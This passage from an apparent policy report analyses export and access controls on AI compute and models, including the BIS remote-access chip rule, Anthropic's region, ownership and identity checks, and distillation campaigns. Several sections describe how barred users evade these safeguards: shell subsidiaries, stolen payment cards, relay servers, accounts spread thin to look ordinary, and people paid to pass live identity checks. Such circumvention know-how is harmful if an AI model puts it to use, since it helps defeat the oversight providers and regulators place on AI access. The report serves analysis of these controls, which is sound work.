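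4. **Volume.** The provider keeps a running total of the computing power that the customer and its affiliates can use across all linked sites.
5. **Reporting.** It keeps records of these checks and passes enough of them to its chip supplier to satisfy the regulator.
6. **Refusal.** If the answers don't hold up, the provider turns the customer away, suspends the account or applies for a licence.

The provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses, because it runs the machines. It can usually confirm that a company exists by checking a public register. It depends mostly on what the customer chooses to disclose about ownership and intended use.

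### The remote-access rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS put much of this check into force for data centres outside the United States. The rule protects against use by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to restricted companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre buys chips for permitted customers and later starts serving restricted ones on this scale, even if the chips don't move. BIS considers each application on its merits.

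The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips to which restricted companies have access. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limit works out at 757.96 chips. A data centre can therefore offer restricted companies 757 H100s without a licence, and needs one at 758. National Law Review did the same sum for other chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
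|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is low. O'Gara and colleagues estimated that training a leading model took more than 100,000 H100s, over 130 times as many. Oracle's reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent would also have been far above the limit. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November after US officials raised concerns.

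However, TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a year stays under the threshold but gets more than five times as much computation as one that rents 7,570 for a week. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same job would take about five months on 757 H100s. V3 is now well behind the best models, but a patient developer can do useful work below the threshold.

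The rule adds up access across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centres are linked if their network connections let them share work and operate as one. For example, two linked sites that each give a Chinese company access to 400 H100s need a licence because together they provide 12.7 million TPP, although each alone is at about half the limit.

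The rule also covers indirect access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or supplies it with models. A data centre may therefore have to ask its customers about their own customers.

BIS handles missing answers much as the FCC did for white space radios. A chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether restricted parties own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must treat that as a red flag. If the seller ships without resolving it, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use. This removes the incentive sellers would have under a more ordinary rule to avoid asking.

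The presumption puts pressure on data centres through their suppliers, which helps BIS because many of them are outside its direct reach. It has less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

### Existing customers and exceptions

Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and notes that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The provision doesn't define "significant volume", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

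The same rule introduced the licence requirement for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement hinders smugglers and also gives BIS some control over new rental capacity in the region where Chinese companies rent the most computing power. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

No licence is needed for computing power that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media feed. The supplier must report the customer, the volume and the checks it made. Systems that generate text, images or other new content don't qualify for this exemption.

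This exception could be large. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance also develops AI models, and the same chips can be used for that and for recommending videos. Katten found a contradiction in BIS's text, since the preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days despite the exception.

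### Whether a rental is an export

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export and re-export of goods, software and technology, and their transfer within a foreign country. Renting out hardware doesn't move it, but BIS holds that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer within the country, even if the same operator keeps the chip in the same rack.

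WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that computing capacity was a service outside its control. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it did not already have the power. That bill would prohibit foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items through a cloud service without a licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

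The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on November 18. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

BIS has its strongest case when a seller ships a chip knowing who will use it, because export rules have long restricted shipments based on their intended use. Its case is weaker for chips that have been abroad for years, since nobody is shipping them. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

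Most contentiously, BIS now argues that the 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered exports to a data centre where a restricted company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has told companies in violation to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

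Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia set a similar limit by telling data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A limit based on share is far looser than the new one. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's limit would let Chinese companies use 49,000, almost 65 times the number that now requires a licence.

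A data centre might comply before a court settles any of this, because losing its supply of new Nvidia chips could ruin it. That incentive depends on BIS being willing to cut off the supply, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS must enforce the rule but may have wanted it less than the other agencies did.

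### Shell companies and the Global Shell Games experiment

A barred company's simplest response is to rent under another name. According to Hindustan Times, industry insiders say that Chinese AI companies are already exploring access to data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. Such an entity can pass an identity check with genuine registration papers, so only the ownership check can expose it.

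The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone can set up a company with a hidden owner. For *Global Shell Games*, published as a report in 2012 and a book in 2014, they posed as consultants who wanted to form a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner, normally from certified copies of identity documents.

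The researchers varied the emails at random to compare the replies. In the baseline version, the supposed customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other versions suggested links to corruption or terrorism, mentioned the international standards, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

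These are shares of replies, and many firms never answered. The exchanges also ended before any purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But a person looking for a careless firm can write to several. If each reply independently had a 22% chance of coming from a firm that required no documents, someone who received ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one such firm (1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92).

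The experiment is more than a decade old, and many countries have since tightened their rules. The United States began requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury in 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted domestic companies. A cloud provider therefore has no complete official list of American companies' owners to consult.

The researchers tested the firms that create companies, not the providers that rent chips to those companies. A provider could demand more evidence than the firm that registered its customer did. A regulator could run the same experiment on compute providers to find out how many do, using invented customers who ask for a few hundred chips. That would give a first estimate of d, the share of prohibited requests that a check refuses.

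### Resellers and divided rentals

A reseller leases a large block of chips and rents them out in smaller amounts. The data centre knows the reseller and the reseller knows the user, so a barred user can get access if either is careless or dishonest. Katten lists opaque resellers among the arrangements that can trigger the licence requirement.

ChinaTalk's main example of the danger is Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, enough to power very roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the world's average power use for each. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

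A supplier's liability under the rule depends on what it knew or should have suspected. A data centre operator that asks the right questions and is told convincing lies may have broken no rule, even though the barred company still gets to use the chips. Audits help if the auditor can trace the work from the reseller to the person who submits it, but a dishonest reseller can submit the barred company's work itself.

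A barred company can also split its demand among unrelated providers. Each provider counts only the chips at its own linked sites and cannot tell that a customer with 700 H100s has similar contracts elsewhere under other names. To rent 100,000 H100s in lots of 757, the company would need 133 providers.

Training a leading model this way would be very difficult. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one building. The sites might also count as linked data centres if the customer joined them into a single system, although no single operator would necessarily see the link. Serving a finished model to users is easier to divide because each request can go to a different site. Small experiments are also easier to divide. The check therefore works better against large training runs than against other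 uses of the same number of chips.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also doesn't make clear whether a data centre must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from it, they would exceed the threshold together but not individually.

Chinese companies can also rent chips located in the United States without a check. The rule applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, and these chips stay in the country. National Law Review and ChinaTalk both conclude that the rule doesn't cover such rentals, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify these customers. The Remote Access Security Act could also close the gap, since a law about remote access depends less on the chip's location than a law about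 exports does.

ChinaTalk estimates that for every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, the computing power available to Chinese companies for leading models would be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would cause a delay of between five and six months. The estimate covers only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the quality of Chinese models because developers can copy techniques and learn from rivals' outputs.

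### How far the comparison with banks holds

Banks also have difficulty verifying who owns a company. US rules require them to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. But National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the Treasury distinguishes between confirming that a named person is real and confirming that this person owns the company. Banks may generally rely on what the customer says about its ownership unless they have reason to doubt it. A compute provider that copied this practice would accept a well-prepared front company.

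Like banks, compute providers earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. *Global Shell Games* measured how an extra payment affects a firm's standards. A data centre that gets most of its revenue from one tenant has an even stronger reason not to check that tenant carefully.

In other ways compute is easier to police than money. A large cluster takes months to build, uses as much electricity as a town and has few possible suppliers, whereas a launderer can split a sum into small transfers and move them through several countries in a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of V3, renting 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion. A new company with no products and no known investors would have trouble explaining such an order. But renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, which an ordinary start-up could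 plausibly spend.

Finance has much stronger supervision. Banks report suspicious transactions to one Treasury agency, which can connect activity that no single bank would recognise as related. US law also makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file above $10,000. Under the remote-access rule, each chip seller collects records from its own customers. Unless BIS gathers and compares those records, nobody will notice when one company is behind 20 rentals.

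The Treasury also imposes large penalties. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and suspicious-activity reporting, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). The case can support either side of the comparison, because regulators punished the firm for neglecting its checks, but a large, closely supervised institution was still neglecting them decades after the duties began, and compute providers have had their duties only since November.

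### Privacy and cost

KYC requires providers to hold copies of passports, ownership charts and descriptions of unreleased products, all of which are attractive to thieves. AI developers also don't want a cloud company looking at their training data and model designs, which they regard as trade secrets.

The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts individuals and small firms, and that a provider can measure volume from its billing records without reading anyone's data. This reply is strong for Egan and Heim's proposal, which aimed only at the largest developers, but weaker for the remote-access rule. If a data centre operator has to add separate customers' use together, it has to check who owns even the small customers to tell whether their combined use crosses the threshold.

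The recommender exception conflicts more directly with privacy. Billing records show that a customer used 5,000 chips all month, but not whether those chips ranked videos or trained a chatbot, so the provider can either inspect the customer's work or trust the customer's description of it.

Operators also have to pay for the checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to need new contracts, a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers, and more information about what those customers do. Even a thorough background check costing $50,000 would be less than 0.4% of a $13 million annual contract. A provider with hundreds of small customers would spend a much larger share of its revenue on checks, because the work per customer doesn't shrink with the size of the order.

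Delays could harm honest providers more than the paperwork does. BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, but its processing times have risen sharply in recent years. A data centre that applied on the first day and is still waiting on February 17 would have to disconnect its restricted customers or risk losing future chips, while a competitor that had disguised such customers as local firms could keep serving them.

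## Account, region and identity checks on model access

Anyone using a model through an API has to send requests to machines that the provider controls or has approved. Checking those requests comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than any other check on AI, because no request can bypass the servers and the provider can make a new decision on each one. Unless someone steals the weights, coverage for that model is close to 1, and leakage depends almost entirely on d, the share of prohibited requests that the provider refuses.

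These checks can fail because a request identifies an account, not the person using it. Anyone with the account's password or key can send a request. Barred users therefore seldom need to break the checks, because they can use permission the provider gave to someone else.

### Region and ownership bans

Anthropic offers Claude only in countries and regions on a published list, which leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Russia. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. A provider can enforce such a list by checking the internet address of each request, but CNA notes that some people in China get round this with a VPN. Anthropic now also checks other clues, such as the time zone on a user's computer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass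 Claude Ban*.

A Chinese company could also open a subsidiary in Singapore and sign up from there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. CNA reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

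A revised version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026. It covers access through the API, cloud platforms and resellers, and clarifies the existing rules without adding a new ban, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. Nationality alone is not a reason for refusal, so a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*.

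In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. If that is still true, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can go to a competitor when Anthropic turns it away. Anthropic also has to find out who owns a customer before it can refuse the sale. Resellers have created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Information. Like the shell companies that rent chips, these companies can show genuine registration papers.

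### Payment and identity checks

A card payment gives the provider a name and a billing country, but the card may not belong to the user. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* cites a CNBC report that people evading the restrictions can buy stolen card details and hijacked AI accounts on underground markets. Anthropic's November rules forbid giving false payment details, reselling access through outside proxies and misstating who the end users are, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

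In 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users to prove their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the request may appear when someone wants to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine check. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

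Providers also need to know their users' nationalities if they are to suspend foreign nationals' access without cutting off everyone else. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and restored them on July 1.

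An identity check shows that a person with a real document was in front of a camera on a particular day. Afterwards, anyone who can log in to the account can use it. The provider could ask for a new selfie at every log-in, but many businesses connect their own software to the API, and that software sends requests with nobody at a camera. Someone who was paid to pass the first check could also be willing to pass the next one for another payment.

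### Tiers for vetted users

Some capabilities are too dangerous to offer to everyone but very useful for defending against attacks. As of September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic has added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme.

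A provider can vet a few hundred organisations individually and agree on a responsible person at each, which it can't do for millions of ordinary accounts. It also knows what each organisation is supposed to be working on, so it can notice unusual requests more easily. A biology tier could work the same way, giving established laboratories answers about dangerous pathogens that the provider refuses to give the public. However, an organisation may have thousands of employees, and the provider still depends on each organisation to control who uses its account.

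Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people creating fraudulent accounts most often exploited the company's educational accounts, security research programmes and offers for start-ups. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three.

A restricted tier protects only the capabilities that the provider keeps out of its general products. According to Engadget, Anthropic created Fable to bring some of Mythos's capabilities to the public. Anyone with a borrowed ordinary account can use Fable.

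### Usage monitoring and account closure

Even after an account passes every registration check, the provider can watch for suspicious behaviour because it receives the account's requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several warning signs. An account may be active around the clock, or a new subscription may reach its usage limit almost immediately. Groups of accounts may act in coordination, and one person's subscription may process a whole company's volume of work.

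Monitoring has to rely on patterns because a single request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Ordinary customers might write something similar. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

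Honest customers can also trigger these warnings. A company's AI agents may work through the night, and a university testing a model may send it thousands of nearly identical questions. A provider that reacts to weaker signs will catch more prohibited use but also close more legitimate accounts.

Anthropic can warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and its figure for the second half was 1.45 million. These totals include every kind of violation, from spam to use in a barred country, so they don't show how many bans were for breaking the region rules.

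### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can use it to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, by asking the model many questions and training on the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude.

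| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Data attached to requests matched senior staff's public profiles |
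| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in each attribution. Its published account describes the evidence but omits the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with all three laboratories.

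The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Spreading the work this thinly makes each account look ordinary. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and MiniMax still had access. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Closing an account also can't recover answers that a laboratory has saved.

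NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused. The three US security agencies allege that since late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They believe the Chinese government probably knew.

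According to the agencies, the companies sent requests directly to the providers' APIs, through cloud platforms and through services that combine many models, and switched automatically when one route closed. Each provider sees only its own part of such a campaign, so the agencies recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and multi-model services compare records. They also recommend monitoring usage and altering answers to suspected distillers.

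The advisory says DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, in which case the advisory's dates are wrong. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but the number of tokens doesn't show how much those tokens contributed to a finished model.

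The Chinese embassy had already dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond to CNBC's questions, according to Adevărul.

Even perfect region bans would not prevent all unauthorised distillation. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his American company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. An account check can establish that a customer is American, but only monitoring might reveal how the customer uses the outputs.

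### Relays

Many barred users reach the models through a relay, a server that forwards requests through accounts registered to other people. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) explain in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers take payment in yuan and send each request through accounts registered abroad.

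The provider sees the relay's address and an approved account but not the customer, who may be one of dozens sharing that account. If the provider closes the account, the relay can move its customers to another one without their noticing.

Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic, searched for these servers in 2026. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks. No hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so almost nine-tenths would remain even if the largest host removed all of its relays.

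The researchers also measured traffic to a group of relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes to 304 relays and received more than 7 terabytes back.

Team Cymru could count relays and measure traffic but could not read the requests or answers, so it could not tell whether any of the traffic was distillation. Seventeen relays sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received only 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considered the large volume consistent with automated querying. The ratio is less informative, because different uses could produce it. Someone collecting long answers to train a model would probably download more than that, but uploads would far exceed downloads for a programmer whose software resends a large body of code with each question, or for a laboratory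 using Claude to grade its own model's answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing.

The number of relays doesn't show how many people use them, since a relay might serve anywhere from a few colleagues to thousands of paying customers. But the scan shows that relays are common and widely scattered, which makes them hard to block by address. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses it found.

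### The price of a verified identity

Fake documents have become less useful now that Anthropic asks users to show their faces live, so some resellers pay real people to open accounts. In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an investigation by the Hong Kong journalist Francis Cheng into Chinese resellers who recruit Indonesians to do this. Claude is available in Indonesia, and the recruits can verify accounts with their own identity cards and faces.

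Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old woman who had answered an advertisement on social media. The brokers gave her an email address and a payment card, and she opened an account and bought a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah, which is about $1 and was roughly 3% of her monthly income. A student recruiter, who had invited about 20 people, said each completed job paid about $3 in total, of which she kept a little over $1. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

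| Payment | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| To a person who opens an account | $1 to $2 |
| To that person and a recruiter together | $3 |
| By a buyer for an identity check, cheapest listing | $10 |
| By a buyer for an identity check, another seller | $20 |
| By a buyer for a finished account, basic plan | $50 |
| By a buyer for a finished account, higher plan | $195 |

The two prices for finished accounts come from HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*. HK01 cautions that photographs of resellers with villagers do not prove that anyone completed a sale. Advertised prices do not prove this either, but Cheng also spoke to people who had done the work and to customers who had bought accounts.

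A $20 charge to pass an identity check may discourage a student, but it would hardly affect the budget of a company training a leading model. Paying someone $3 to open each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found would cost $72,000. Identity checks for all of them would cost $480,000 at the $20 resale price. Subscriptions would add to either figure. For comparison, DeepSeek put the computing cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million.

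The recruiting networks also existed before Anthropic introduced its checks. Some brokers had already arranged identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and used the same people for Claude. In 2019 an investor in Beijing paid about $90 for another person's documents. Cheng notes that an Indonesian worker's fee in 2024 was about 98% lower, but that compares a buyer's price with a worker's pay. Buyers now pay $10 to $20, which is about 80% to 90% less than the investor paid.

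Repeated identity checks would add little to the cost if workers charged the same fee each time. Another $3 a month would be less than 4% of the $80 a month that one seller charges for a basic account. But the seller would have to stay in touch with a villager hundreds of kilometres away, which could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

### What account closures achieve

Account closures cause buyers more trouble than the price of an identity. Some sellers guarantee only that a customer can log in once, and one warns that Anthropic may ban an account immediately after it passes the check and that the seller won't give a refund. A $195 account costs $6.50 a day if it lasts 30 days, but $39 a day if Anthropic closes it after five. The buyer then also has to find another account and may lose unfinished work.

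Buyers also have little protection from sellers. Cheng describes a researcher who paid about $190 for an account and found that someone had already changed the password. After the researcher complained publicly, the seller offered a refund, but it had not arrived when Cheng wrote.

Some customers tolerate repeated account losses. A Chinese entrepreneur with four employees told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 accounts and had often bought replacements. The accounts were still worth the money to him because Claude solved problems that he thought would defeat a programmer earning $7,500 a month. He recently found that Google's Gemini can solve problems Claude couldn't, and he might buy more Gemini access if he loses another Claude account. Anthropic would then have succeeded in refusing him, but he would still be using an advanced American model.

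Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping this abuse completely is very hard but that slowing it down is worth the effort, Adevărul reports. The campaign figures give this some support. If Anthropic had closed each fraudulent account after 100 exchanges, 16 million exchanges would have taken 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Identities alone would have cost $480,000 to $3.2 million, at $3 to $20 each, and coordinating so many accounts would have given Anthropic more signs to look for. Faster detection therefore raises a distiller's costs much more than adding a few dollars to the price of each identity.

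The evidence on deterrence is less encouraging. According to ASIS International, a House committee found in 2026 that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls. A June article in Just Security argued that companies' technical defences had not changed the incentives and would not deter Chinese laboratories. Neither contradicts Klein, who was defending delay and higher costs.

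Users who broke Anthropic's access rules may have accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports this estimate, which the newspaper Vedomosti calculated from the company's stock market filing. It includes unauthorised resale as well as use in barred countries. Because the estimate is a share of revenue rather than of prohibited attempts, it doesn't measure leakage, but it does show that a great deal of paid use got past the checks.

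Anthropic said that it needs time to find and block violators, and that they keep paying until it does. It therefore earns money from every delay, as a data centre does with a barred tenant. Its stock market listing gives it a reason to act, since investors may not want revenue from customers the company has promised to exclude. It strengthened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October.

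### The burden on legitimate users

Stricter checks also affect people who are allowed to use the service. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* cites a post by a Russian living in New Zealand, a supported country, who said they lost their account immediately after passing an identity check with a Russian passport. The reason for the ban is unclear, but under Anthropic's policy the passport alone should not have mattered.

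A ban can disrupt a whole organisation. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer describes their organisation losing access with no explanation. None of its administrators could see usage or billing, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too. They wondered whether questions about fertiliser had caused the ban, but could not change their behaviour without knowing the reason.

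Of about 35,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2025, Anthropic granted roughly 1,000, or 3%. That could mean most bans were correct, or that people with good cases had trouble proving them. The figure also leaves out legitimate users who moved to another provider instead of appealing.

Help Net Security reports that US agencies suggest sending suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. This makes it harder for a distiller to know when to change accounts, but it could also hide mistakes from the users they affect. A wrongly suspected university would get worse answers, might publish misleading test results, and would not know to appeal. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on wrongly refused users to complain, and a secret downgrade removes that safeguard.

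Identity checks also require users to trust more companies with their documents. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users feared their data would be stored and used for other purposes. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the documents or selfies, and that its verification partner, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can still view them on Persona's systems, for example to decide an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a legal demand.

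People who avoid these checks by using a relay take a much larger privacy risk. The relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so its operator can read and alter prompts, code and answers. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services*, a summary of the research paper *Your Agent Is Mine*, lists nine cases of tampered commands, 17 leaks of access keys and one theft of cryptocurrency. Those numbers exclude operators who only kept copies, which customers cannot detect. An operator could also sell the saved answers to a laboratory for distillation.

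The Indonesians who lend their identities have even less control. They don't know who uses the accounts or who keeps copies of their documents, and any record of abuse will have their names on it. If a villager later wants her own account, Anthropic might already have banned her.

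## Licensing developers, and the models and chips no licence reaches

Account checks control who can use a model after a company has released it. Under a developer licence, the company itself would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing any model above some threshold. The regulator could attach conditions to the approval, and withdraw it if the company broke them or the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

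Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how such a licence could grow out of the reporting duties that governments were then introducing:

1. **Before training.** The developer tells the government about a planned training run. In later years it would also have to submit evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch.
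2. **During training.** The developer protects the weights from theft. Large data centres report how heavily customers use their chips, so that nobody can train a leading model in secret.
3. **Before release.** Independent testers examine the model. The regulator then authorises its release or asks for more tests or stronger safeguards.

The threshold in this scheme is 10²⁶ operations in total, about the size of the largest training runs in 2024, and it would rise over time. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training a model, and often learns what the model can do only afterwards. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of new chips, so the licence depends on the checks on chips and rented compute.

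### The American events of 2026

The United States has no such licensing law. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026. Yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

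The framework comes from the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The framework is voluntary, and that section of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, the framework can affect a release but is little use for stopping a training run.

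The government turned to a compulsory power ten days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
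| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
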